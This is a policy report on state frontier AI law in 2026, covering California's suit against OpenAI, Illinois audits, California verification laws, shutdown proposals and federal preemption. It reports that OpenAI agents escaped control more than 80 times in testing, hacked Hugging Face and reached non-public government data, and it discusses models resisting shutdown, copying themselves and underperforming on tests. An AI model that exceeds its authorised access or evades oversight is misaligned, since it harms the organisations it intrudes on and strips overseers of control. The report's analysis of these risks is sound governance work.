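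According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by refusing to detail all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

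Bonta and his office have sometimes described the figure of 80 too loosely. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office's announcement, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, refers to "at least 80 cyber incidents". IBTimes UK notes that these are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent can escape its developer's control without attacking anyone. The state is still seeking details, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the incidents were serious.

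The number of incidents matters to the debate over SB 53 even if most were minor, because OpenAI had to report an incident only if it injured somebody, caused catastrophic damage or met the conditions for deception. The state learned the number because it was investigating an attack that the victim had noticed.

### Two claims under older law

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the introduction cites SB 53, and news reports on the 31-page filing, such as AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), describe no claim under the act. A breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. But the allegations that Bonta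 has emphasised do not depend on SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by assuring people that it tested dangerous models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. To win on this point, the state has to show that members of the public were likely to be deceived, but not that anyone relied on the assurances.

SB 53's own ban on misleading statements is narrower and has a good-faith exception. Under the older law, Bonta does not have to argue that OpenAI's assurances concerned a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

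Two other allegations involve duties similar to those in SB 53. California accuses OpenAI in the complaint of breaking its internal policies and, according to NPR, accuses it of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. But an internal policy may not be part of the published framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow, and the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers shows how hard it can be to prove that the company broke a loosely worded commitment.

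The state also alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. IBTimes UK reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's models accessing non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told KQED that if a foreign state had broken into Hugging Face this way, it would probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the act applies to intentional intrusions, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this one.

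Bonta's answer is that the wrongdoing lies in decisions people made before the attack. The complaint refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction. It alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If the court accepts that reasoning, a developer could be liable for an attack that no employee ordered. OpenAI could argue that the attack was unprecedented and that foreseeing some risk of escape is different from foreseeing this attack. Its concession about early signals will make that argument harder, although it conceded this in hindsight.

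The public nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI told anyone. In California, a public nuisance is a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people, and a public official can ask a court to end it. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and people online. In the complaint, quoted by NPR, the state raises concerns about attacks on power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions.

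The nuisance claim looks less certain than the deception claim. Few organisations have reported intrusions, so the state must rely heavily on the danger of future attacks. But California courts have applied nuisance law well beyond noise and pollution. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld the liability of companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous. Bonta makes a similar allegation about OpenAI's testing.

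### Penalties and court orders

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

That is less than half of SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. The complaint also names 100 unidentified defendants, which complaints in California often do so that parties can be added later.

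But a court could count violations by the number of misleading statements, or the number of people who received them, rather than by incident. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the Unfair Competition Law and a related law on false advertising. The trial court had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, but the total was large because the court counted individual communications. With two defendants and the maximum penalty, Bonta would need 200 violations to reach $1 million. He could probably find that many easily if the court counted each customer who read a misleading assurance, but would probably find it very hard if the court counted each assurance only once.

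The other remedies may matter more to a company of OpenAI's size. The complaint asks for injunctions, restitution of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and disgorgement (giving up profits from the alleged misconduct). NPR reported that the state also wants damages, but the complaint's title lists only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief". Disgorgement could be expensive, but the state would have to connect profits to the practices it calls unlawful. OpenAI earns its revenue mainly from models it has released, and the complaint is mostly about pre-release tests.

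An injunction could require OpenAI to improve its monitoring or strengthen isolation, and a judge could punish the company for disobeying, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. If Bonta wins, a state court could set the kind of minimum safety standard that the legislature left out of SB 53, though only for one company and on the evidence in one case. A general trial court would also have to decide technical questions on which the industry has no settled standards.

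### OpenAI's response

OpenAI has not accepted that it broke the law. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state seemed to be singling OpenAI out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, its notices to affected organisations, and a new framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals.

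Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models also hacked into systems they should not have entered. These disclosures could help OpenAI show that its practices were normal for the industry, and they raise a fair question about why the state has sued only one company. They are a weaker defense against the allegation of deception, because if OpenAI promised strict controls that it did not have, the promise was misleading whatever its competitors were doing.

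The claim of transparency is also only partly convincing. OpenAI published much more about the Hugging Face attack than SB 53 would have required, and it brought in outside reviewers. But the public learned from the state's lawsuit that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

A few days after filing the suit, Bonta defended it in his weekly newsletter and accused OpenAI of ignoring red flags (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). As of early December, no court had ruled on the allegations.

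### SB 53 alongside general law

SB 53 has played no visible part in the state's response to the first large incident since it took effect. Its defenders can reply that the legislature never meant it to work alone, since the act leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact. In September 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, Bonta warned OpenAI about the safety of ChatGPT. "All antitrust laws apply, all consumer protection laws apply, all criminal laws apply," he said in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). He made the same argument when he announced the lawsuit, comparing AI to cars and toys.

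A state can try to restrict frontier AI development without a frontier AI law, although the attempt may fail. Florida is not among the three states whose incident-reporting laws Arnold and Llerena examined, but its Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. The suit relied on consumer protection law, negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Florida later sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

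General law is less effective at giving the state early information, which was the main purpose of SB 53. In the Hugging Face attack, the gap in SB 53 probably made little difference to the state, because OpenAI announced its role publicly on 21 July, sooner than the law would have required a confidential report and in more detail than it requires. The gap matters more when no victim notices a loss of control. Hugging Face had the skill to detect an intrusion and chose to publicise it, but a smaller organisation might have done neither.

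Lawsuits can also discourage companies from volunteering information. NPR reports that California based its complaint partly on OpenAI's disclosures. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that share more will face more scrutiny. A competitor's lawyers could reasonably conclude from this case that it is safer to publish less. Requiring every large developer to report would weaken that incentive, because staying silent would be illegal.

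Enforcing general law also depends on an Attorney General who is willing to sue. Bonta sued OpenAI despite California's financial interest in its AI companies, but another Attorney General might not. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

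In September, Bonta joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general who urged Congress to regulate large AI models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and Newsom ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. Senator Wiener told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong but that his work is not finished.

Defenders of SB 53 as one law among several are right that the state can punish a developer under other laws, but this does not explain why a developer should be able to lose control of its agents dozens of times without telling OES. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, along with other events that reveal unexpected abilities or security failures. They would also let a state office adjust the list as the technology changes.

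Requiring companies to report more incidents could produce too many reports. The governor's expert report recommended a short list of harms for this reason, and OpenAI alone has now admitted to more than 80 losses of control. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report less urgent events periodically, and that laws allow them to combine and anonymise the details. For most of OpenAI's incidents, a few lines in a quarterly summary might have been enough for OES to see that the problem was recurring.

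## From disclosure to verification: Illinois's audits and California's proposals

California and New York make developers publish a lot of information, but neither state requires an independent body to check it. A transparency report can be accurate and still omit an important weakness in a test. Readers cannot tell whether the developer tested its model competently, whether a redaction hides something serious, or whether the company follows its framework for models it has not released. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements, but the state can enforce that ban only if someone discovers that a statement is misleading. California learned how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents because the Attorney General was already investigating the company.

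An outsider with access to a developer's records could answer many of these questions. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require, while a safety evaluation tests how dangerous the model is. A developer with a dangerous model can pass a compliance audit if its framework requires little.

Illinois will require compliance audits from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documents that developers write themselves to independent verification. California has passed two laws to organise the people who would do this work. Its governor also wants to make safety evaluations compulsory, but the legislature has not yet agreed.

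### Illinois's annual audit

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May 2026, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act copies California's definitions of frontier models, large frontier developers and catastrophic risk. It takes its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, register of large developers, fees and maximum penalties from New York.

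Only large frontier developers need an audit. They must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. Their duty to have a framework under Illinois law also begins on 1 January 2028, so the first published audits may not appear until late that year or in 2029. Lawmakers originally planned for the act to apply a year earlier. The X Radio, a local news outlet, reported that late amendments also clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets, in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI.

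Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance only with section 10, which covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as a check on the act's obligations in general. Incident reporting falls under section 15, so the auditor does not directly check whether the company reported every incident it should have. But the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor can check whether the company did what it described.

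The act does not license auditors, but an auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result, though it still chooses and pays the auditor.

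Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The developer can require them to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The act does not expressly require auditors to test a model or repeat any of the developer's tests.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given senior staff the responsibility and power to carry out the rules. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the kinds of information reviewed, and any conflicts of interest.

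Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to both the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer can still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The act gives the state no express right to the unredacted version, so the auditor may know more about a developer's failings than the officials who enforce the law.

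Suppose Alder, the invented company with $4 billion in revenue, promises in its framework to test every new model for dangerous cyber abilities before release. In 2028 it releases four models but tests only three. An auditor who compares the framework with Alder's internal test records should notice the gap, and Alder would have to publish the finding, with any permitted redactions. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. If Alder had promised to test only "where practicable", the auditor might accept its explanation for not testing the fourth model and conclude that it had substantially complied.

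A developer that fails to get an audit faces the same maximum penalties. When an audit finds a violation, the developer can be penalized only if the Attorney General decides to sue.

### Employee reports and federal substitutes in Illinois

Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with regular updates to the person who made a report and to the company's leaders. SB 53 already requires the same, so these rules are stronger than New York's but not California's, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois goes further than California on whistleblowers.

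Illinois does make some smaller additions. Employees responsible for safety can report to the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline. The act protects them if they report any violation of it, including a developer's failure to get an audit. The act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith reports of violations, according to LegiScan's summary. That should help employees outside the safety teams.

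Illinois also allows developers to follow an equivalent federal standard. California limits this option to incident reporting, while Illinois extends it to any part of its act that the federal standard matches. But Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to or stricter than its own.

Connecticut also passed an AI law in 2026, but a narrower one. Davis Wright Tremaine counts only California, New York and Illinois as having comprehensive frontier AI safety laws.

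### California's auditors and verifiers

California considered compulsory audits in 2025 but dropped them from SB 53. In 2026 it started with legislation on auditors instead. Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and AB 1405 became law the same day, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with California law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, concerns independent verification organisations, which have expertise in assessing an AI model's risks and deciding how to measure them. In its analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called them "effectively super-auditors". Ordinary auditors would check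 whether a model met the legal minimum, while verification organisations could assess whether it went beyond that.

California's Government Operations Agency must take steps to select and regulate verification organisations by 1 January 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards and report their findings to the legislature. Each verification organisation must send the agency and the legislature an annual report. The first is due no sooner than 12 months after the agency designates the organisation.

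SB 813 does not require audits. The digest of the enacted law lists duties for the agency and the verification organisations, but none for developers. The governor's office describes AB 1405 as creating a register of auditors and standards for them, and mentions no requirement that developers hire one.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have given developers a reason to have their models certified voluntarily. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Dropping that protection removed a possible incentive to look for a lenient certifier, but it also left developers with little legal incentive to seek verification until another law requires it.

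### Newsom's November recommendations

In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Newsom signed an executive order telling agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405 and asking experts to suggest further changes. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), the order asked the experts to consider independent audits and an emergency shutoff, but did not require a shutoff.

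On 18 November, Newsom released the resulting recommendations. The Government Operations Agency had prepared them in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services (OES) and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who had earlier proposed that governments license private bodies to regulate AI, and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under Biden.

The most important change would let the state decide what counts as adequate safety. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), proposes that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The announcement applies the standards to "all AI companies", but UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying a report by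 Anadolu Agency, describes them as rules for major developers of advanced models. A bill would have to specify which companies are covered, since standards for every AI company would reach far beyond SB 53.

Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and send state regulators their unredacted findings, so California officials would see more than Illinois's law guarantees Illinois officials. The state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or lacked technical skill. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts also suggested that officials consider assigning evaluations to organisations instead of letting each developer choose its evaluator.

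Developers would have to report more kinds of incidents, and the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that an imminent catastrophic risk would require a report within 24 hours. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, closing one of the main gaps critics found in SB 53.

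#### Emergency shutdown orders

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Newsom's proposal would also let state officials order a shutdown if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. Developers would be mainly responsible for containing a failure, and the state would step in only if they could not or would not act.

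An order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it temporarily. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and they would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. OES would then investigate and update its safety guidance. The limits on these orders matter because a mistaken order could cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on the model for harmless work.

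A shutdown could mean stopping a training run, disabling agents or restricting access, and developers would have to plan it with their cloud providers. According to Al Bayan, independent bodies would periodically test these plans to check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The state report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers would be difficult to disable. A shutdown order would therefore work best on a model that its developer still hosts, and might do little once others have downloaded the weights.

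#### Limits on AI that builds AI

The state also wants power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The concern is that as each model builds the next, people could lose the ability to understand or control development. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could cap the practice to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

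The disclosure would give officials something to measure, but compute is an imperfect guide here too. A company could use a lot of compute on routine automated experiments, or very little while letting a model make the most important decisions.

### What is law and what is not

The November recommendations are not binding. California officials cannot yet order a shutdown in the way the report proposes, and no California law requires a frontier developer to undergo an independent safety audit.

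| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Requires an annual compliance audit of each large frontier developer |
| California SB 813 | Law, with a deadline of 1 January 2028 for the agency | Sets up a system for selecting verification organisations |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Registers AI auditors and sets standards for them |
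| Newsom's September order | Issued | Tells agencies to speed up both California laws and study further measures |
| Newsom's November recommendations | Proposal | Would require state standards, independent testing and shutdown plans |

Newsom is trying to turn the recommendations into law quickly. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that on 23 November he said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. On 1 December he said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and he would issue an order the following week so agencies could begin preparing before the bills passed. He did not name the lawmakers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026).

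McNerney has proposed a bill to establish safety standards and mandate safety evaluations, which SB 813 does not require. Senator Josh Becker has proposed what Jefferson Public Radio describes as a first-of-its-kind "pacing" bill for AI development. The name suggests it would address how fast companies develop AI, and not only how outsiders check the results.

Newsom would prefer a special session, because laws passed in one could take effect immediately. But the new legislature was due to take office on 7 December, so the decision will probably fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes over in January. Becerra has called the recommendations "a starting point" and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports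 that safety advocates also support the recommendations.

### Coverage, detail and sorting reports

California still has to implement SB 53, whatever the legislature does next. In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues argue that early choices will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. They consider which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how the state should sort information about incidents.

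Audits would make it more important that the law cover the right companies. As more models cross the fixed compute threshold, more large developers will need auditors from the same small pool. But raising the threshold too far could exempt a capable model trained with less compute. Because the three laws use the same thresholds, the lists of developers that New York and Illinois will publish could help California find companies that have wrongly decided SB 53 does not apply to them.

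An auditor can verify a precise promise in a developer's framework more easily than a vague one. But if the framework specifies every test, the developer might keep using an outdated test because changing it would require a new public justification. Ziosi and colleagues would let developers choose their practices, as long as the state can verify their claims.

OES will find it harder to sort incident reports if California adopts Newsom's wider reporting rules. With a 48-hour deadline, some reports would arrive before companies had finished investigating. OES would need to distinguish harmless test failures from flaws that could soon cause serious damage, perhaps at another developer with a similar model. A shorter deadline for imminent danger would help with the most urgent cases, but OES would also need technical staff to notice patterns among the minor ones.

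Ziosi and colleagues, who do not regard SB 53 as the final stage of American AI governance, write that California will need to strengthen independent evaluation, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

### Who audits the auditors

The Business Software Alliance, a technology trade group, raised concerns about auditors' experience and cost in a letter about an earlier version of AB 1405. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summarised them as "the industry is still developing and audits are costly". Illinois asks auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but accountants' standards do not explain how to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming in a test.

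Supporters can reply that a legal duty would create demand for auditors and give people a reason to train. The 2028 dates leave some time, and California's working groups could develop standards before most audits begin. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit first. These are good reasons to phase in audits, but setting a date in a statute does not guarantee that there will be enough competent auditors by then. If there are too few, developers may hire auditors who can check documents but would miss a badly designed experiment.

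Cost is a weaker objection for the companies that Illinois covers. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. That is 0.08 percent of $500 million, the revenue above which Illinois requires an audit. An annual audit might cost more, since METR's figure is for one incident and excludes staff, but a large developer could probably afford it.

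The figure is more relevant to independence. METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack, and OpenAI provided the access free of charge. METR therefore relied on the company it was examining to supply an expensive tool. Illinois bans financial interests between auditor and developer but does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free access on that scale would count.

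Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the audit's result does not remove this pressure, because a developer can hire a different auditor the following year.

Financial auditing had a similar problem. Arthur Andersen sold consulting services to Enron while auditing its accounts. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and created a board to inspect audit firms. California's proposals would go further by weakening the developer's control over who examines it. They would license verification organisations and have officials assign their work, neither of which Illinois does.

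Staff also move between the two sides. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Michael Chen, who both contributed to the Carnegie report, have since joined Anthropic and OES respectively. Such moves show why the committee considering AB 1405 tightened its limits on people moving between auditors and the companies they audit. They do not show that either contributor was biased, and a ban would keep experienced people out of a field that has too few.

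Box-ticking is harder to prevent. An Illinois auditor could find that a developer "substantially complied" with a weak framework, and the public might take that to mean the developer's models are safe. Standards set by the state would give auditors an independent benchmark, but developers could learn to pass those tests too without making their models much safer.

A compliance audit would still have been useful in the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers. An auditor with access to internal records could have established whether the company had assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control, which outsiders could not determine from its system card. The examination of internal controls that Illinois requires could also reveal that a safety team had no real power to delay a release. Auditors could make both findings without a settled method for measuring how dangerous a model is.

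An annual audit may come too late, however. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within about two months of each other in 2026, so an auditor could discover a skipped test long after the public had started using the model. California's proposal for testing throughout development addresses that better, but it would need more evaluators, deeper access and faster decisions than the Illinois audit.

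## The federal executive against state AI laws: Colorado, Utah and the threat of suits

While Illinois was adding audits and California was planning tests and shutdown orders, the Trump administration was trying to get states to drop their AI laws or leave them unenforced, mainly through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. A year later, no court had struck down a state AI law because of the order, but Colorado had replaced its AI law while a federal challenge was pending, and a frontier safety bill in Utah had failed after the White House objected to it.

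### What a president can do without Congress

Executive Order 14365 cannot displace state AI laws by itself, because Congress has given the president no general authority to override them. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this argument within days of the signing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order directs agencies to act "consistent with applicable law".

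A president can still put pressure on a state. The Justice Department can sue, although a judge decides the case. Agencies can announce that an existing federal statute conflicts with a state law, although courts may disagree. The White House can also ask state politicians to drop a bill, which requires no legal authority.

The federal government can also use funding to put pressure on states, but Congress controls the terms. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway funding from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court said such conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the money. An agency can add conditions only as far as Congress has allowed, and Congress did not mention state AI laws when it created the broadband programme that Trump's order uses to put pressure on states.

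At the signing, Trump said that AI developers needed "a central source of approval" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). The order does not create one. If it had succeeded in removing SB 53, no federal safety duty would have replaced that law.

### Executive Order 14365 and its results

The White House order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names only one state law, Colorado's. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified "onerous" ones. The evaluation had to cover, at a minimum, laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose or report information. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not dictate a model's outputs, but they do compel disclosure, so Commerce could have tried to list them in the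 second group.

| Task in the order | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state laws | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January, merged into a broader task force in October |
| Commerce Department's evaluation of state laws | 11 March 2026 | Missed the deadline, and still unpublished in June |
| Notice barring states with onerous laws from some broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Missed the deadline, with no guidance on that money by 30 September |
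| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on state laws that alter truthful outputs | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July, not final by 29 November |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce identifies onerous laws | Depends on the missing evaluation |
| Recommendation to Congress for a federal law | None | White House framework published on 20 March |

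#### The missing list

The broadband condition applies to states whose laws Commerce identifies, and the FCC's 90-day period starts only once Commerce has identified them, so a delay at Commerce holds up both. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that Commerce's evaluation was more than a month late. In June, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) wrote that Commerce had still not published it. Broadband Breakfast's 29 November review of the year's federal moves does not mention an evaluation.

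No known federal list includes SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In February, two members of Congress, from Colorado and New York, raised their own states' AI laws, including the RAISE Act, with the Commerce Secretary (Rep. Gabe Evans's office, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter*, 2026). The law firm Baker Botts points out that a listing would not invalidate a state law. A company would still have to obey the law unless a court blocked it.

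By early December, the Justice Department had not sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act either. In August, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) called it unclear whether the administration would challenge the California, New York or Illinois laws.

The FCC proceeding is the part of the order that overlaps most with SB 53. It would consider a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws. If the FCC adopted a weak standard and the courts accepted it, companies might no longer have to follow California's framework or incident rules. The FCC would first have to show that Congress gave it power over AI developers. It mainly regulates communications by wire and radio, which do not obviously include training a model.

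#### The task force

Pam Bondi, then the US Attorney General, created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January. Her memo made challenging state AI laws the task force's "sole responsibility", according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). Over the following months, the Justice Department joined one suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado and supported another against Minnesota.

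In a memo of 13 October, Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new body is mainly meant to coordinate action against foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse advanced AI. It also coordinates the department's civil suits over advanced AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The department can still sue a state, but it no longer has a team dedicated to such suits.

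#### The broadband money

The order threatens one part of the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, a $42.45 billion fund for high-speed internet. A state with an onerous AI law would lose its "non-deployment" funds, which can pay for job training, telehealth and similar uses instead of new networks. About $21 billion remained after states had planned their networks, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026).

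How much broadband money a state could lose has little to do with its AI laws. New Hampshire received $18.6 million for networks and had nearly $200 million left, so it could lose more than 90 percent of its money. Clark's *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved. Construction Comes Next* reports that Illinois will spend about 80 percent of its allocation on networks, which leaves only about a fifth at risk.

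The order also requires Commerce to explain in its notice how a patchwork of AI laws endangers federally funded broadband. That explanation would help the government argue in court that the condition relates to the money's purpose. The link is weak, however, because a duty to publish a safety framework does not make it harder to lay fibre.

Commerce has so far approved the network plans of states with frontier safety laws. It approved California's on 17 July and Illinois's on 25 August, seven weeks after Illinois enacted SB 315. Illinois was the last state to get approval, but the federal official in charge attributed this to an inefficient plan. California accepted $1.4 billion in early November (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*). The terms were disputed, but *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality* (Keith,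 2026) describes the contested condition as concerning broadband prices, service terms and net neutrality, not AI.

On 30 September, a bipartisan group of senators was still asking Commerce to explain how states could use the non-deployment funds. The delay affects every state, with or without an AI law, so a state would have gained nothing yet by repealing one.

The order also asks every federal agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants. A state that already had a conflicting AI law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. If California signed one covering SB 53, the law would remain in place, but the Attorney General could not enforce it. California has not announced such an agreement.

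### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, rather than frontier safety. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" against protected groups. xAI sued the state's Attorney General, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company claimed the act violated free speech, due process, equal protection and the limits on state interference with interstate commerce.

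On 24 April, the United States joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It said the law pushed companies to adjust their systems by race and sex by making them responsible for unintended differences in outcomes between groups. It also objected that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. In announcing the move, the Justice Department said such laws made companies "infect their products" with ideology.

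Colorado did not oppose the government's entry into the case, and the parties agreed to pause it. Under the court's order of 27 April, the state may not investigate or penalise violations until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. xAI does not have to make that request until Colorado finishes writing the rules to implement the law. The order also covers any replacement law that the legislature passed in the same session.

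Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May. Broadband Breakfast describes it as based on notice, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The court had not ruled on any of xAI's claims by mid-November, and Colorado had never had to answer them.

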